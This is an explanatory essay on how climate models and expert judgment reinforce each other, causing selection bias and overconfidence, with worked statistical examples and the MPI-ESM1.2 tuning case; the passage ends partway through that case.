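# Feedback Loops Between Models and Expert Judgment: Selection Bias and Overconfidence

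## What is the feedback loop between models and expert judgment?

A feedback loop between models and expert judgment arises when specialists build a model, learn about the world partly from its results, and then use what they learned to decide whether that model, or the next one, is realistic. A model here is a set of equations or a computer program that estimates something in the world, such as future temperatures or the profit of a business. Expert judgment is a specialist's assessment that goes beyond what a calculation or measurement alone provides. Modellers need both, and each can correct the other. But if the judgment came largely from earlier models, its agreement with a new model is weaker evidence than it looks.

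The loop can cause selection bias, a distortion that occurs when the results people keep or report differ systematically from all the results they could have obtained. It can also cause overconfidence, in which people state ranges that contain the true value less often than they claim.

The clearest case is climate sensitivity, the long-run global warming that would result from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Williams and Grant (2024), in *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement*, note that scientists have studied this number for over 150 years, but think it has become a poor measure for comparing climate models. In its sixth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3 kelvin (K), equal to 3°C of warming, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K and a very likely range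 of 2 to 5 K. Scientists cannot measure climate sensitivity directly because nobody has observed the planet settle after a doubling. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, say that any analysis of it rests on unavoidable subjective decisions.

Suppose all earlier models gave values between 1.5 and 4 K, and a new model gives 5 K. Its builders will probably recheck the code and reconsider some settings. If it had given 3 K, they would probably have moved on. This difference in scrutiny pulls results towards the values people already accept.

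(Climate scientists also use the word "feedback" for physical processes, such as a change in clouds, that strengthen or weaken an initial warming. The loop is a separate matter and concerns what people do with models.)

### The steps of the loop

The feedback loop starts with the choice of equations. A climate model cannot contain the whole climate, so its builders decide which processes to include and how far to simplify them. For processes that are too small for the model's grid or poorly understood, they write a simplified sub-model, called a "parameterization", and weigh its accuracy against the computing time it needs. Majszak and Jebeile (2023), in *Expert judgment in climate science*, stress that no single best model exists at this stage, because several defensible sets of choices can represent the climate equally well, and modelers use judgment to choose among them.

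Modellers then tune the model, which means changing its settings or components in the light of its results. Many settings stand in for processes that the model leaves out, so nobody knows their exact values. Modellers adjust them until the model's large-scale behaviour matches certain observations. They have to decide which settings to adjust and which observations to match, and research groups decide differently. According to Majszak and Jebeile, these priorities can change how strongly the finished model responds to a change in its inputs. Sometimes modellers tune directly to the quantity of interest, as when a German group tuned its model to a climate sensitivity of about 3 K.

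Next the experts learn from the model. They run it, study the simulated climate, and get a sense of which climate features tend to occur together. This is legitimate and useful, and is much of the reason for building the model. But their idea of a plausible warmer world then comes partly from simulations. Majszak and Jebeile list model results among the sources climate experts draw on in formal surveys, along with evidence about past climates and theoretical considerations.

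The experts use that background to judge how realistic a model is. They choose which variables matter, such as temperature or rainfall, and define the scores that measure the fit. They also look at ensembles, which are sets of models or model runs considered together, and often treat agreement within an ensemble as a sign that a result is robust. Some give better-scoring models more weight.

Finally, the experts' judgment influences the next model. Results that pass evaluation become common knowledge, and the next team compares its first result with them.

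Observations enter the loop at several of these points, but they do not settle everything. If two settings fit the twentieth century about equally well but imply different amounts of future warming, modelers choose between them based on what seems reasonable, and earlier models have shaped that judgment.

### Why unequal checking is enough

The bias can arise even when every correction is valid, although modellers can also do harm by adjusting a result until it looks right.

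The mechanism is easiest to see in spreadsheets, a simpler kind of model. Grossman (2008), in *Accuracy in Spreadsheet Modelling Systems*, looked at how business people check the spreadsheets they use for forecasts and investment decisions. Nobody will ever know the true output of many of these spreadsheets. Grossman argues that users rely instead on "perceived accuracy", the distance between the output and what they expected to see. They look for a mistake if the output surprises them, and otherwise get on with the analysis. Spreadsheets that deliver expected results therefore systematically get less checking, which Grossman calls expectation bias. His evidence is thin. It comes from classroom observation and conversations with spreadsheet users, some of them formerly in banking and consulting, and no experiment supports it. But the logic does not depend on how common the habit is, as a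 small invented example shows.

Suppose a hundred teams build climate models that would all give 4 K if nobody made mistakes. Sixty teams make none, twenty make a mistake that adds 1 K, and twenty make one that subtracts 1 K, so the raw results average exactly 4 K. All the teams believe the true value is between 1.5 and 4 K, so only the twenty that got 5 K check for mistakes. Each finds a real mistake, fixes it correctly and gets 4 K. The twenty teams that got 3 K see no reason to check and publish their results.

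The average is now 3.8 K. Every correction was sound, half of the mistakes are gone, and the typical model is better than before. But the average has moved away from the right answer, because the corrected errors used to cancel the remaining ones. The range has also narrowed, from 3–5 K to 3–4 K. A newcomer who surveys the hundred results will find nothing above 4 K and may well treat that as an upper limit supported by all hundred models.

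How much unequal checking matters depends on where the accepted range sits relative to the mistake-free answer. If that answer had been 2.75 K, the middle of the range, mistakes of 1 K in either direction would have left every model inside the range, and nobody would have checked their code. Mistakes of 2 K in either direction would have led both groups to check. Neither case biases the average. Unequal checking biases it when the range is off-centre, which is also when new models would be most useful for showing that the range is off-centre.

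Grossman describes a second habit that makes things worse. Users who have decided that a surprising output must be a mistake tend to debug only until the surprise is acceptably small. Suppose a model should give 4.5 K but contains two mistakes, one adding 0.6 K and one subtracting 0.7 K. It gives 4.4 K, which looks too high to the team. They find and remove the first mistake, and because the new result of 3.8 K is inside the accepted range, they stop looking. The fix was correct, but it increased the model's error from 0.1 K to 0.7 K. Grossman allows that the search may instead convince the user that the output was right and that they can learn from it.

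### What the loop does to the evidence

Erica Thompson, who works on modelling and public policy at University College London, described the feedback loop between climate models and expert judgment in a 2022 preprint. She mainly argues that models and judgments that people develop together are not fully independent sources of information. Majszak and Jebeile cite the preprint on how models and expert judgment depend on each other.

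An expert may evaluate a model informally, for example by calling one simulated pattern "more realistic" than another, or an output outside some range "unlikely". Such a judgment is an outside check on the model only to the extent that the expert's sense of realism came from somewhere other than similar models.

The other consequence is that an ensemble is not a random sample of possible models, although many statistical methods treat it as one. If it were, the spread of its results would be evidence of the remaining uncertainty. But research groups build models on overlapping ideas about what a good model looks like, and an ensemble contains whatever models the groups had and were willing to submit. Such collections are usually called "ensembles of opportunity". In *For a Pluralism of Climate Modelling Strategies*, Baldissera Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson (2024) state that one could read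 an ensemble as a set of equally plausible pictures of the climate if its members did not depend on each other. They add that the IPCC's framework itself encourages modelling groups to share goals and make their models comparable, which presumably does little for variety.

This matters most for structural error, which comes from missing or wrong equations and cannot be removed by any choice of settings. *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) explains that scientists commonly use ensembles of different models to gauge this kind of uncertainty. If every model in the ensemble leaves out the same process, the spread of their results does not reflect the omission. Spreadsheet checks have the same limit. Grossman describes a firm that rebuilds its clients' models from scratch and compares the outputs, and he points out that the comparison cannot reveal an error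 that both versions contain.

Thompson makes an important concession. Observations still constrain the process, so she does not conclude that climate scientists know nothing. Her own feeling, which she labels as expert judgment, is that the plausible ranges for quantities like climate sensitivity are too narrow, especially at the end furthest from anything people have observed. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the logic of the loop does not supply its size. Where observations are strong, the loop might shift a result by a trivial amount. (She also proposes two ways out: committing to tests before building a model, and building very different kinds of model.)

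Majszak and Jebeile have a more favourable view of judgment. They argue that experts can go beyond models because they combine several lines of evidence, including physical theory and data on past climates, and that a judgment based on such evidence is more than a copy of model output. This seems right, but they also acknowledge that the process of forming a judgment is opaque, and outside a few formal surveys nobody records how experts reached theirs. So an outsider usually cannot tell how much of a given judgment comes from theory and how much from the last generation of models.

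### Engines, cameras and the climate

Thompson borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's description of financial models as "an engine, not a camera". The phrase now has three senses, and only one describes the feedback loop.

The title of MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) goes back to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1953 that economic theory was an engine for analysing the world and not a photograph of it. Friedman meant that a theory can be useful without reproducing every detail. MacKenzie made the stronger claim that financial economics altered the markets it studied. In 1973 economists published what became the standard theory of option prices, and in the same year the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago. MacKenzie asks how the theory then affected prices. Under the test he proposed in 2004, which Maki quotes in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, a model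 is "performative" if its practical use moves prices towards greater compliance with it, so that using the model helps to make it true.

Climate models may influence how much carbon dioxide people emit, and through that how warm the planet gets, but they do not change climate sensitivity, the warming that a given doubling of carbon dioxide would bring. *MacKenzie's Engine* (Healy, 2006) contrasts a Chicago exchange, which exists only because people keep acting it out, with Halley's Comet, which would carry on without them. Climate sensitivity is like the comet in this respect. Thompson takes a weaker idea from MacKenzie, that the particular way people happened to build a model influences how they frame and understand the situation.

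The distinction matters for what happens to an error. If traders adopt an option formula and prices move towards it, the formula becomes more accurate. In the feedback loop, models and judgments can move towards each other without any change in what they are estimating, and their shared answer can stay wrong until an observation exposes the error.

### Model-land, and why judgment has to stay

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes model-land as a hypothetical world in which people evaluate simulations against other simulations and every problem is well defined. Probabilities computed in model-land are correct only there. The paper's economic example is a family of models that many central banks used before the 2007–08 financial crisis. These models had no financial sector, so a banking collapse could not occur in them.

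Judging models by their track record avoids relying on expert judgment that earlier models may have influenced, but this works only for some tasks, which Thompson and Smith call "weather-like". A weather model that produces a forecast every six hours for five years yields about 7,300 forecasts, and its users can compare each with what happened. Forecasts of closing exchange rates can be checked in the same way. In "climate-like" tasks, the outcome lies further ahead than the working life of the model. For example, nobody will observe the temperature of 2100 in time to evaluate and improve a model from the 2010s. Good performance on past data helps, but someone must still judge whether it will carry over to conditions outside the record, because the model contains no information about what its builders left out.

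Publishing the raw output doesn't avoid the problem either. Thompson and Smith point out that presenting a model's frequencies as real-world probabilities implicitly assumes that the model's structure is perfect. That is a much bolder judgment than most experts would make. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson, in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, therefore want expert judgment to have a central role in local climate projections, and Nguyen (2024) wants experts to translate model outputs openly into claims about the actual world.

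The IPCC's 2013 report used expert judgment to adjust the results of climate models. The models produced a central 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the lead authors judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. This raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from one in ten to about one in three. Thompson and Smith remark that these scientists had worked on the underlying models and simulations, so the correction came from inside the feedback loop. Their large adjustment is evidence against the simple view that experts believe whatever their models produce. Nobody can check for decades whether it was large enough.

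## When does agreement between a model and its experts count as evidence?

An expert's agreement with a model is evidence for the model to the extent that the expert would probably have disagreed if the model were wrong. An expert who has already learned from the model is less likely to disagree with it, even if it is wrong. Three invented examples show how much this weakens the evidence. They use climate sensitivity in kelvin, but the arithmetic would be the same for any quantity.

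### Counting the same model twice

Suppose an expert uses her own evidence, perhaps on past climates, to estimate a climate sensitivity of 4 K with a standard deviation of 1 K. The standard deviation is the typical size of an error. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds are smaller than one standard deviation and 95% are smaller than about two. A model gives 3 K, and its errors are as large as hers but unrelated to them.

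She should weight each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Both precisions are 1, so she takes the plain average, 3.5 K. Precisions add, so the combined precision is 2 and the new standard deviation is 1/√2, or about 0.71 K. So far she has made no mistake, because she has learned something from the model that justifies her greater confidence.

Now an assessor combines the expert's judgment with the model's result as if they were two separate sources. The expert's estimate gets a weight of 2 and the model a weight of 1, which gives 3.33 K with a standard deviation of 0.58 K. This counts the model twice. If the model is counted *k* times, the estimate is (4 + 3*k*)/(1 + *k*) and the standard deviation is 1/√(1 + *k*). Counting it ten times gives 3.09 K and 0.30 K, although nobody has learned anything since the first time. The 95% range shrinks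 from 2.1–4.9 K when the model is counted once to 2.5–3.7 K. The expert's original evidence, which pointed to 4 K, now lies three standard deviations from the combined estimate and looks like an outlier.

One result from a model can reach an assessment by many routes, such as a colleague's talk, a review article, an ensemble average that includes the model, or a later model whose builders used the first as a guide. Each route looks like a separate source.

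Double counting also makes the expert a poorer check on the model. Suppose she rejects any model whose result differs from her own estimate by more than 2 K, and a faulty model's error adds 3 K on average. If she uses the estimate she made before seeing the model's result, she will reject the faulty model 76% of the time and a sound one 16% of the time. If she first averages her estimate with the model's result, the gap between them halves. She will then reject the faulty model only 24% of the time and almost never reject a sound one.

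Her approval is therefore weaker evidence that the model is sound. Someone who initially gives the model a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to 78% if she approves without having seen the result beforehand, but only to 57% if she approves after averaging it in.

In this example, she could fully repair the check by rejecting models at a distance of 1 K instead of 2 K, because she knows exactly how far the model shifted her judgment. An expert who has worked with models for twenty years does not know the size of that shift, and the formal methods for removing shared information from combined judgments need at least an estimate of it.

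### What independence has to mean

The mistake in the assessment was to treat two connected sources as independent. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, pointed out that how much agreement among climate models matters depends on how independent the models are, and complained that the climate literature did not address this. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, found a strong consensus that the models are not independent, but no agreement on what independence meant or how to deal with the lack of it. They proposed returning to the definition in probability theory.

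Two events A and B are independent if learning B does not change the probability of A. This is the wrong requirement for two sources of information about the same thing. Two good thermometers in one room give similar readings because both respond to the temperature, and nobody would want them to be unrelated. The useful property is conditional independence. A and B are conditionally independent given the true value S if

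P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) × P(B | S),

where the bar means "given". An equivalent condition is P(A | B and S) = P(A | S). In words: if you already knew the true value, learning what one source gave would not help you predict the other. The sources may agree because both are close to the truth, but the error of one carries no information about the error of the other.

The expert in the example fails this test once she has seen the model. Suppose the true value is 3 K and the model gave 5 K. If she had not seen the model, your best prediction of her estimate would be 3 K. Since she averaged it in, your best prediction is 4 K. The correlation between her errors and the model's is now 0.71. If the assessment's author took this correlation into account, he or she would give the model zero weight alongside her judgment, because her estimate already includes the model in the right proportion.

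Conditional independence affects how a researcher can combine evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, a researcher multiplies the prior probability of each possible value of S by the probability of the evidence given that value. If two pieces of evidence, A and B, are conditionally independent given S, the researcher can multiply by P(A | S) and then by P(B | S). Otherwise, the second factor must be P(B | A and S), the probability of B given S once A is known. The assessment's author used P(B | S) where P(B | A and S) was required.

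Annan and Hargreaves show what would follow if climate models were independent estimates scattered around the truth. Based on 19 models from CMIP3, an older round of the international project that collects climate model runs, the true climate sensitivity would lie within 3.2 ± 0.3 K with 95% confidence. Scientists could make that range as narrow as they liked by building more models and averaging them, without understanding the climate any better. But models in real ensembles tend to be wrong in the same places, and the ensemble average stays biased however many models are added.

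Annan and Hargreaves also describe a test for copying between models. A hypothetical researcher sees the outputs of 24 unnamed models and has to pick out one particular model. If she guesses, her chance of being right is about 0.04. She then sees the output of another, named model from the same institute. If she does better by giving more probability to the outputs that resemble it, the two models are not independent given the ensemble. Annan and Hargreaves tried this on nine pairs of models from the same institutes, and the typical probability on the correct output rose to 0.09. The test can show that two models resemble each other more than the rest do. But because it uses no observations of the real climate, it can't detect errors that all the models share, which are the kind the feedback loop would mostly produce.

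A more worrying example, from the second half of their paper, shows that observations may not offer a way out of the loop. Annan and Hargreaves used a very simple climate model to simulate both the warming of the twentieth century and the cooling at the Last Glacial Maximum, about 20,000 years ago. Both depend on climate sensitivity and on the effect of airborne particles, mainly industrial pollution for the recent warming and dust for the ancient cooling. They first held the sensitivity at 3.5 K and let the two particle effects vary separately. Knowing the ancient cooling then did not help to predict the recent warming, so the two lines of evidence were conditionally independent. Next they assumed that the two particle effects had the same strength. Each line of evidence looked the same as before on its own, but their errors were now strongly correlated. Two sets of observations can thus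 become dependent through an assumption in the model used to interpret them, and an expert who cites both may be relying on that assumption twice.

Annan and Hargreaves treat probability as a description of a researcher's own beliefs, and conclude that "ignorance implies independence". If you do not know how to use B to improve your prediction of A, then A and B are conditionally independent for you. This view is consistent, but it allows a reader who has no idea that the experts consulted the model to count their agreement as independent evidence, and that reader will be overconfident. A reader who knows how climate scientists are trained has less excuse, even without the details, because they have good reason to expect some correlation.

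### How many sources are twenty sources?

With more than two sources, correlation has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose *n* sources have errors of the same typical size σ, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation *r*. The squared standard deviation of their average is then

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For *m* independent sources it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

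*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Twenty sources with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. Treating them as independent makes the standard error (the typical error of the average) too small by a factor of √10.5, or about 3.2. The table gives the effective number of sources for some other cases.

| Correlation between errors | 5 sources | 20 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
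|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

An ensemble of sources is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent sources, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Adding sources averages out their individual errors but not the error they share. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in practice, limits the ensemble to the equivalent of ten independent sources.

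This formula covers only the simplest case. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) considered the more general case of sources whose errors follow any joint normal distribution. They derived upper bounds on the combined precision of dependent sources and remarked that these bounds tend to be very low. They also calculated the information's value to a decision maker and found that the value of one more source can fall quickly when the sources are dependent.

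The factor of 3.2 may understate the problem, because it assumes that the analyst knows how large each source's error typically is. Usually nobody knows the truth, so the analyst estimates the size of the errors from the spread of the sources around their average. A shared error does not show up in that spread, because it moves every source in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the spread is 0.71 times the true typical error, so the stated standard error is too small by a factor of 4.6.

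The models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 if the real climate behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the models. With twenty models and the truth, there are 21 values, and each is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. The truth therefore lies outside the models' range with a probability of 2 in 21, or nearly 10%. If the models were independent estimates centred on the truth, the probability would be about one in 500,000.

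Some climate scientists have tried to correct for dependence by estimating an effective number of models and then reasoning as if they had that many independent ones. One analysis put the number for CMIP3 at eight. Eight independent estimates would all fall on the same side of the truth only once in 128 times, so the full range of the ensemble, 2.1 to 4.4 K, would contain the true sensitivity with 99% confidence. Annan and Hargreaves object to this reasoning and find the result hard to believe, given the limitations all climate models share. The invented case supports their general objection, because its effective number of 1.9 gives the correct error for the average but the wrong estimate of how often the truth falls outside the range.

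Annan and Hargreaves suggest, more modestly, that scientists might regard the models as independent samples from a distribution that represents their collective understanding of the climate, but call even this optimistic. Under this reading, a large ensemble gives a good picture of what scientists currently think. It doesn't establish whether they are right, and neither does agreement from an expert whose views come from the same collective understanding.

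### When surprising results disappear

The calculations so far count every result, but in this last invented example some are discarded. Suppose many models give climate sensitivities that are normally distributed around 3 K with a standard deviation of 1 K, and that 3 K is both the correct value and the one experts accept. The modellers discard every result more than 1 K from the accepted value. About 68% of the results remain. Their average is still 3 K, but their standard deviation is only 0.54 K. Anyone who measures uncertainty by the spread of the remaining results will state a range little more than half as wide as it should be.

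Now suppose that the accepted value is 4 K, one standard deviation too high, and the modellers apply the same rule. They keep only the results between 3 and 5 K, fewer than half of the total. The average of these results is 3.72 K, which is 0.72 of the way from the correct value to the accepted one. All the remaining models agree with the experts to within 1 K because the modellers discarded the rest. This agreement is no evidence that 4 K is right, since the same rule would have produced similar agreement around any accepted value within the range of the models' results.

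Suppose the experts take the surviving average as their new accepted value, and each new generation of models has the same distribution as before. If the modellers still tolerate differences of 1 K, the average of the survivors falls to 3.52 K, then to 3.37 K, and continues towards the correct value. Selection delays the correction by several generations but doesn't prevent it. But suppose the modellers also take the survivors' standard deviation as their new tolerance, so that they become stricter as the results seem to converge. The averages are then 3.72, 3.66 and 3.65 K, while the standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.28 and then to 0.16 K. The average settles near 3.64 K with hardly any spread, and the community becomes almost certain of a wrong value even though every generation of models was right on average before selection.

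So becoming less tolerant as results converge is more dangerous than having a prior opinion. The arithmetic cannot show whether real modellers do this.

### Using the same data to tune and to confirm

Dependent agreement still provides some evidence. Two sources with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.33 independent ones, and the expert who averaged in the model's estimate still gave a weak reason to trust it. Several philosophers of science have argued that critics of climate modelling dismiss dependent evidence too quickly, an argument that is most developed for model tuning.

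Many climate scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot also support it. They consider this circular, because a model adjusted to reproduce the twentieth-century temperature record will naturally match that record. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, answer that this rule does not follow from Bayesian reasoning, one of the main accounts of how evidence supports hypotheses. They distinguish a base model, which has settings with unknown values, from its specific versions, in which every setting has a value. Tuning shows that some versions fit the data better than others. This already confirms those versions relative to the rest, which hardly anyone would dispute.

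Their more controversial claim is that the same data can support one base model over another. The probability of the data under a base model is an average over its versions, weighted by how plausible each version was before the data came in. One base model can therefore be better supported either because its versions fit better on average or because the versions that fit well were the more plausible ones to begin with.

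In an invented example, models A and B each have one unknown setting with four possible values, all equally plausible beforehand. The data have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 under the four versions of A, and 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 under the versions of B. Tuning picks the version with probability 0.4 in each model, so someone who saw only the tuned versions would judge the models equally good. But the average probability across all four versions is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so the data support A over B by two to one. The modellers have used the same data to choose the setting and to compare the models without making an error.

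Steele and Werndl find real examples in climate modelling. Harvey and Kaufmann compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. They used temperature records to estimate the cooling effect of aerosols, small airborne particles whose influence is very uncertain. All the best-fitting versions included natural influences, so the same records supported that kind of model and halved the plausible range for the aerosol effect. In two studies by Knutti and colleagues, by contrast, two base models fitted the data with the same range of aerosol values, so the data favoured neither model. If one of them had needed an implausibly strong aerosol effect to fit, the data would have counted against it.

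But the argument requires that the plausibility of each version be judged before the data are considered, which matters a great deal for experts who have already seen the model. Steele and Werndl give the example of a detective who names a rich lady as the most likely murderer because of an earring and some strands of hair at the scene. If he then looks at the earring and the hair again and grows even more certain, he has counted them twice. They accept that climate scientists can double-count in the same way when the data have already influenced their initial judgments of plausibility.

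In the example of models A and B, suppose an expert has seen earlier results and knows that the first setting works. Asked how plausible each setting was beforehand, she gives the first a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The averages become 0.32 for A and 0.28 for B, so A's two-to-one advantage almost disappears. B fits with only one setting in four, yet its average is now nearly three times what it should be. An expert with hindsight therefore gives too much credit to a model that needed the right setting to succeed.

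Steele and Werndl propose asking what the scientist would have believed without the data. They concede that it is unclear how to construct such beliefs and that philosophers disagree about what they mean. The exercise seems feasible for a detective considering a single earring as evidence, but an expert who has worked with climate models for an entire career would have to imagine having had a different education.

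Even when data support one model over another, they may give little reason to think either is right, because the correct model may not be among those compared. To judge whether it is, a scientist would have to estimate how probable the data are if none of those models is adequate. Steele and Werndl ask how anybody could do this for a hypothesis that nobody can specify. They say climate scientists disagree about how serious the problem is, especially for predictions of the far future. Experts who know only one family of models are badly placed to judge, since the alternatives they can imagine probably resemble those models.

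Mathias Frisch's reply, *Predictivism and Old Evidence* (2015), defends a weak form of predictivism, the view that a successful prediction supports a hypothesis more than a fit to data that were already available does. He claims this only for some cases, including model tuning.

Bayesian averaging in principle penalises a model that could have fitted almost anything, but the penalty is only as good as the list of model versions and the plausibility assigned to each. Climate modellers rarely write these down before they begin tuning. Predicting new data makes up for the missing record, because if the model could not have been adjusted to the data, there is no need to reconstruct how much room for adjustment there was. On this reading, Frisch and the Bayesians are closer than they seem, and his advice is safer for a field in which few people can say what they believed before they saw the results.

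Frisch also faces a difficulty when an expert has seen both the model and the data. Suppose a team tunes its model to temperature but not rainfall, and the model then reproduces the rainfall record. If an expert who knew that record chose the model from among ten, the rainfall data influenced the selection even though no one used them for tuning. The match counts fully as a successful prediction only if the data were new to everyone who had a say in choosing the model.

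Steele and Werndl have since qualified their position. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they grant that some statistical methods support part of the case for separate data. Their main example is cross-validation, in which a modeller tunes the model to part of the data and scores it on the rest, usually several times with different splits. This guards against a model that fits only the peculiarities of one data set, but it does not help with an expert who knows the whole record, because she cannot set part of her memory aside. In *Model-Selection Theory* (2018), Steele and Werndl still call the blanket rule against double use too crude. They think its defenders must either restrict it to certain cases or accept a more complicated version, depending on which account of evidence they adopt.

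### What agreement among dependent sources can still show

Scientists call a result robust if it stays the same when they change the model or the method. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considered three ways robustness might support a claim. If at least one model in the group is likely to be right about a claim, and all of them agree on it, then the claim is likely to be true. If the models would probably have disagreed had the claim been false, their agreement should raise scientists' confidence in it. And if several models support a claim separately, the case for it is more secure, because the others still support it if one turns out to be flawed. Parker concluded that when the climate models of the time agreed about future climate, they had not clearly met the conditions for any of the three. She did not conclude that the agreed claims are false or that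 no other evidence supports them.

If an expert has already seen the models, her agreement does little to strengthen any of the three arguments. If she believes a model is right because of the models' results, her belief adds no further evidence that it is. She is also less likely to disagree with a false claim than she would have been had she not seen the models. And if the models turn out to be flawed, her support will be of little help, because she will lose much of her reason for agreeing.

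Parker's later book, *Climate Science* (2024), describes a kind of robustness that rests on jury theorems. These show that if voters are each right more often than not and vote independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. Suppose five models each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no claim that was as likely to be true as false beforehand. If the models are independent and all support the claim, the probability that it is true is 88%. If four of them are copies of the fifth, the probability is only 60%. If an expert with the same 60% record simply repeats the models' result in this case, counting her as a sixth independent juror would wrongly raise the 88% to 92%. If she saw the result and then found her own reason to accept it, that reason would deserve some weight, but less than an independent vote.

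Parker contrasts this with the explanatory account of robustness in Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). On Schupbach's account, agreement on a result always has several possible explanations, one of which is that the result is correct. A new method adds support if it would probably have given a different result if a rival explanation were true. When it gives the same result anyway, scientists can rule that rival out. Schupbach uses this test instead of asking whether the sources are independent in general.

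Parker applies this to the record of global temperature. Research groups combine measurements from weather stations and ships, remove jumps caused by changes of instrument or location, and either fill the gaps between stations or leave them open. Groups that made different choices, partly with different data, found that the past decade was about 1°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Their agreement counts strongly against the explanation that one group's corrections created the warming, even though the groups share many of the original measurements and so are far from fully independent.

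Schupbach's account probably gives the best answer to the question of dependence, because it makes the answer depend on which shared error someone has in mind. Suppose an expert agrees with a model after studying its results for years. She may have learned the answer from the model, and her agreement cannot rule this out, because she would have agreed in that case too. But if she has read the code and redone part of the calculation by hand, her agreement counts against a programming mistake. So the agreement of an expert who has seen the model can be strong evidence that the program works as intended, but weak evidence that the intended equations describe the climate.

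In *The Unity of Robustness*, Corey Dethier argues that agreement among models is just as valuable as agreement among experiments. This challenges a common view among philosophers that agreement among experiments confirms a claim, while agreement among models only shows that they share assumptions. According to Dethier, the same factors determine the value of agreement in both cases, and theories of confirmation have no separate rule for models.

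This seems right, and although Dethier's comparison is with experiments, the reasoning should also apply to experts. How much their agreement counts as evidence depends on how reliable they are and how their errors are related. Critics who dismiss an ensemble because its members share assumptions should ask whether the experts on a panel do too, since they read the same papers and often trained in the same few institutes. Scientists who treat a panel's agreement as a separate check on the models should ask how many of its members got their expectations from those models. Even if a panel and an ensemble are equally reliable and their members' errors are equally related, the two together may not provide twice as much evidence as either alone.

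Under the formula for the effective number, twenty models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.9 independent sources. Adding twenty equally accurate experts, whose errors have the same correlation with each other and with the models', raises this to 1.95. Adding instead one equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to the models' would raise it to 2.9.

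## How do expectations shape climate models and the results that get reported?

Modellers rarely publish the versions they abandon, so it is hard to tell whether they discard surprising results. *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) does describe an abandoned version, developed at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. It had a climate sensitivity of about 7 K, which the group decided was unacceptable, so they changed the model until the figure was about 2.8 K.

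### From 7 K to 2.8 K

The institute's previous model had a sensitivity of 3.5 K. After using it in CMIP5, the round of the international model comparison that preceded the IPCC's 2013 report, the group found several programming errors in it. Some affected the conservation of energy, and others concerned clouds that cover only part of a grid cell. The group corrected the errors and finished the new atmosphere model in October 2013, but soon found that the sensitivity had roughly doubled. In the corrected model, low clouds in the tropics dissolved quickly as the climate warmed. These clouds mostly reflect sunlight, so losing them led to more warming.

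Grossman's account of spreadsheets fits the first part of this story, since a model with an unremarkable sensitivity of 3.5 K went into an international ensemble with its errors undetected. But the group later found the errors even though the result looked normal, and correcting them moved the sensitivity away from the accepted range.

The group knew the old model already warmed more over the twentieth century than thermometers recorded, and doubling its sensitivity would increase the mismatch. They did not want to undo the corrections. Extra cooling from aerosols could have offset some of the warming, but they had no plans to add any. So they decided to lower the sensitivity. They aimed for 3 K and, when this proved difficult, discussed rejecting any version above 4 K. They never had to settle on a lower limit, because no version came out much below 3 K. Mauritsen and Roeckner suppose the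 group would have rejected anything below 2 K.

The usual way of measuring climate sensitivity is slow. Modellers first run the model until its ocean settles, which takes hundreds or thousands of simulated years and weeks or months of computing. Then they quadruple the carbon dioxide, simulate another 150 years, extrapolate to the point where the warming would stop, and halve the result. The Hamburg group instead ran only the atmosphere for ten years, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea surface 4 K warmer, and measured how much more heat escaped to space in the warmer run. The corrected model lost about half as much extra heat per degree as its predecessor, so they put its sensitivity at about twice the old 3.5 K. Both runs could finish overnight, so the group could change a setting one day and judge the resulting sensitivity the next.

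The most effective setting controlled how strongly shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. With weak mixing, as in the 7 K version, rising air reached higher and rained out more of its water, which left the layer between about 1 and 3 km dry. Nearly all the cloud that affected sunlight was then in the lowest kilometre, which dries out as the climate warms. In an early test, the group increased the mixing tenfold. Rising air then left more moisture higher up, so clouds formed there too, and in a warmer climate the increase in cloud at that height roughly offset the loss below.

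Further changes brought the sensitivity back up to 4.8 K, which the group confirmed with a full-length run. They identified the settings responsible, but the next version had too little rain over tropical land and sea ice that was too thin. They had earlier fixed these same faults with changes that turned out to raise the sensitivity. They reached an acceptable compromise only after finding another useful setting, which affected stratocumulus, a type of low, sheet-like cloud.

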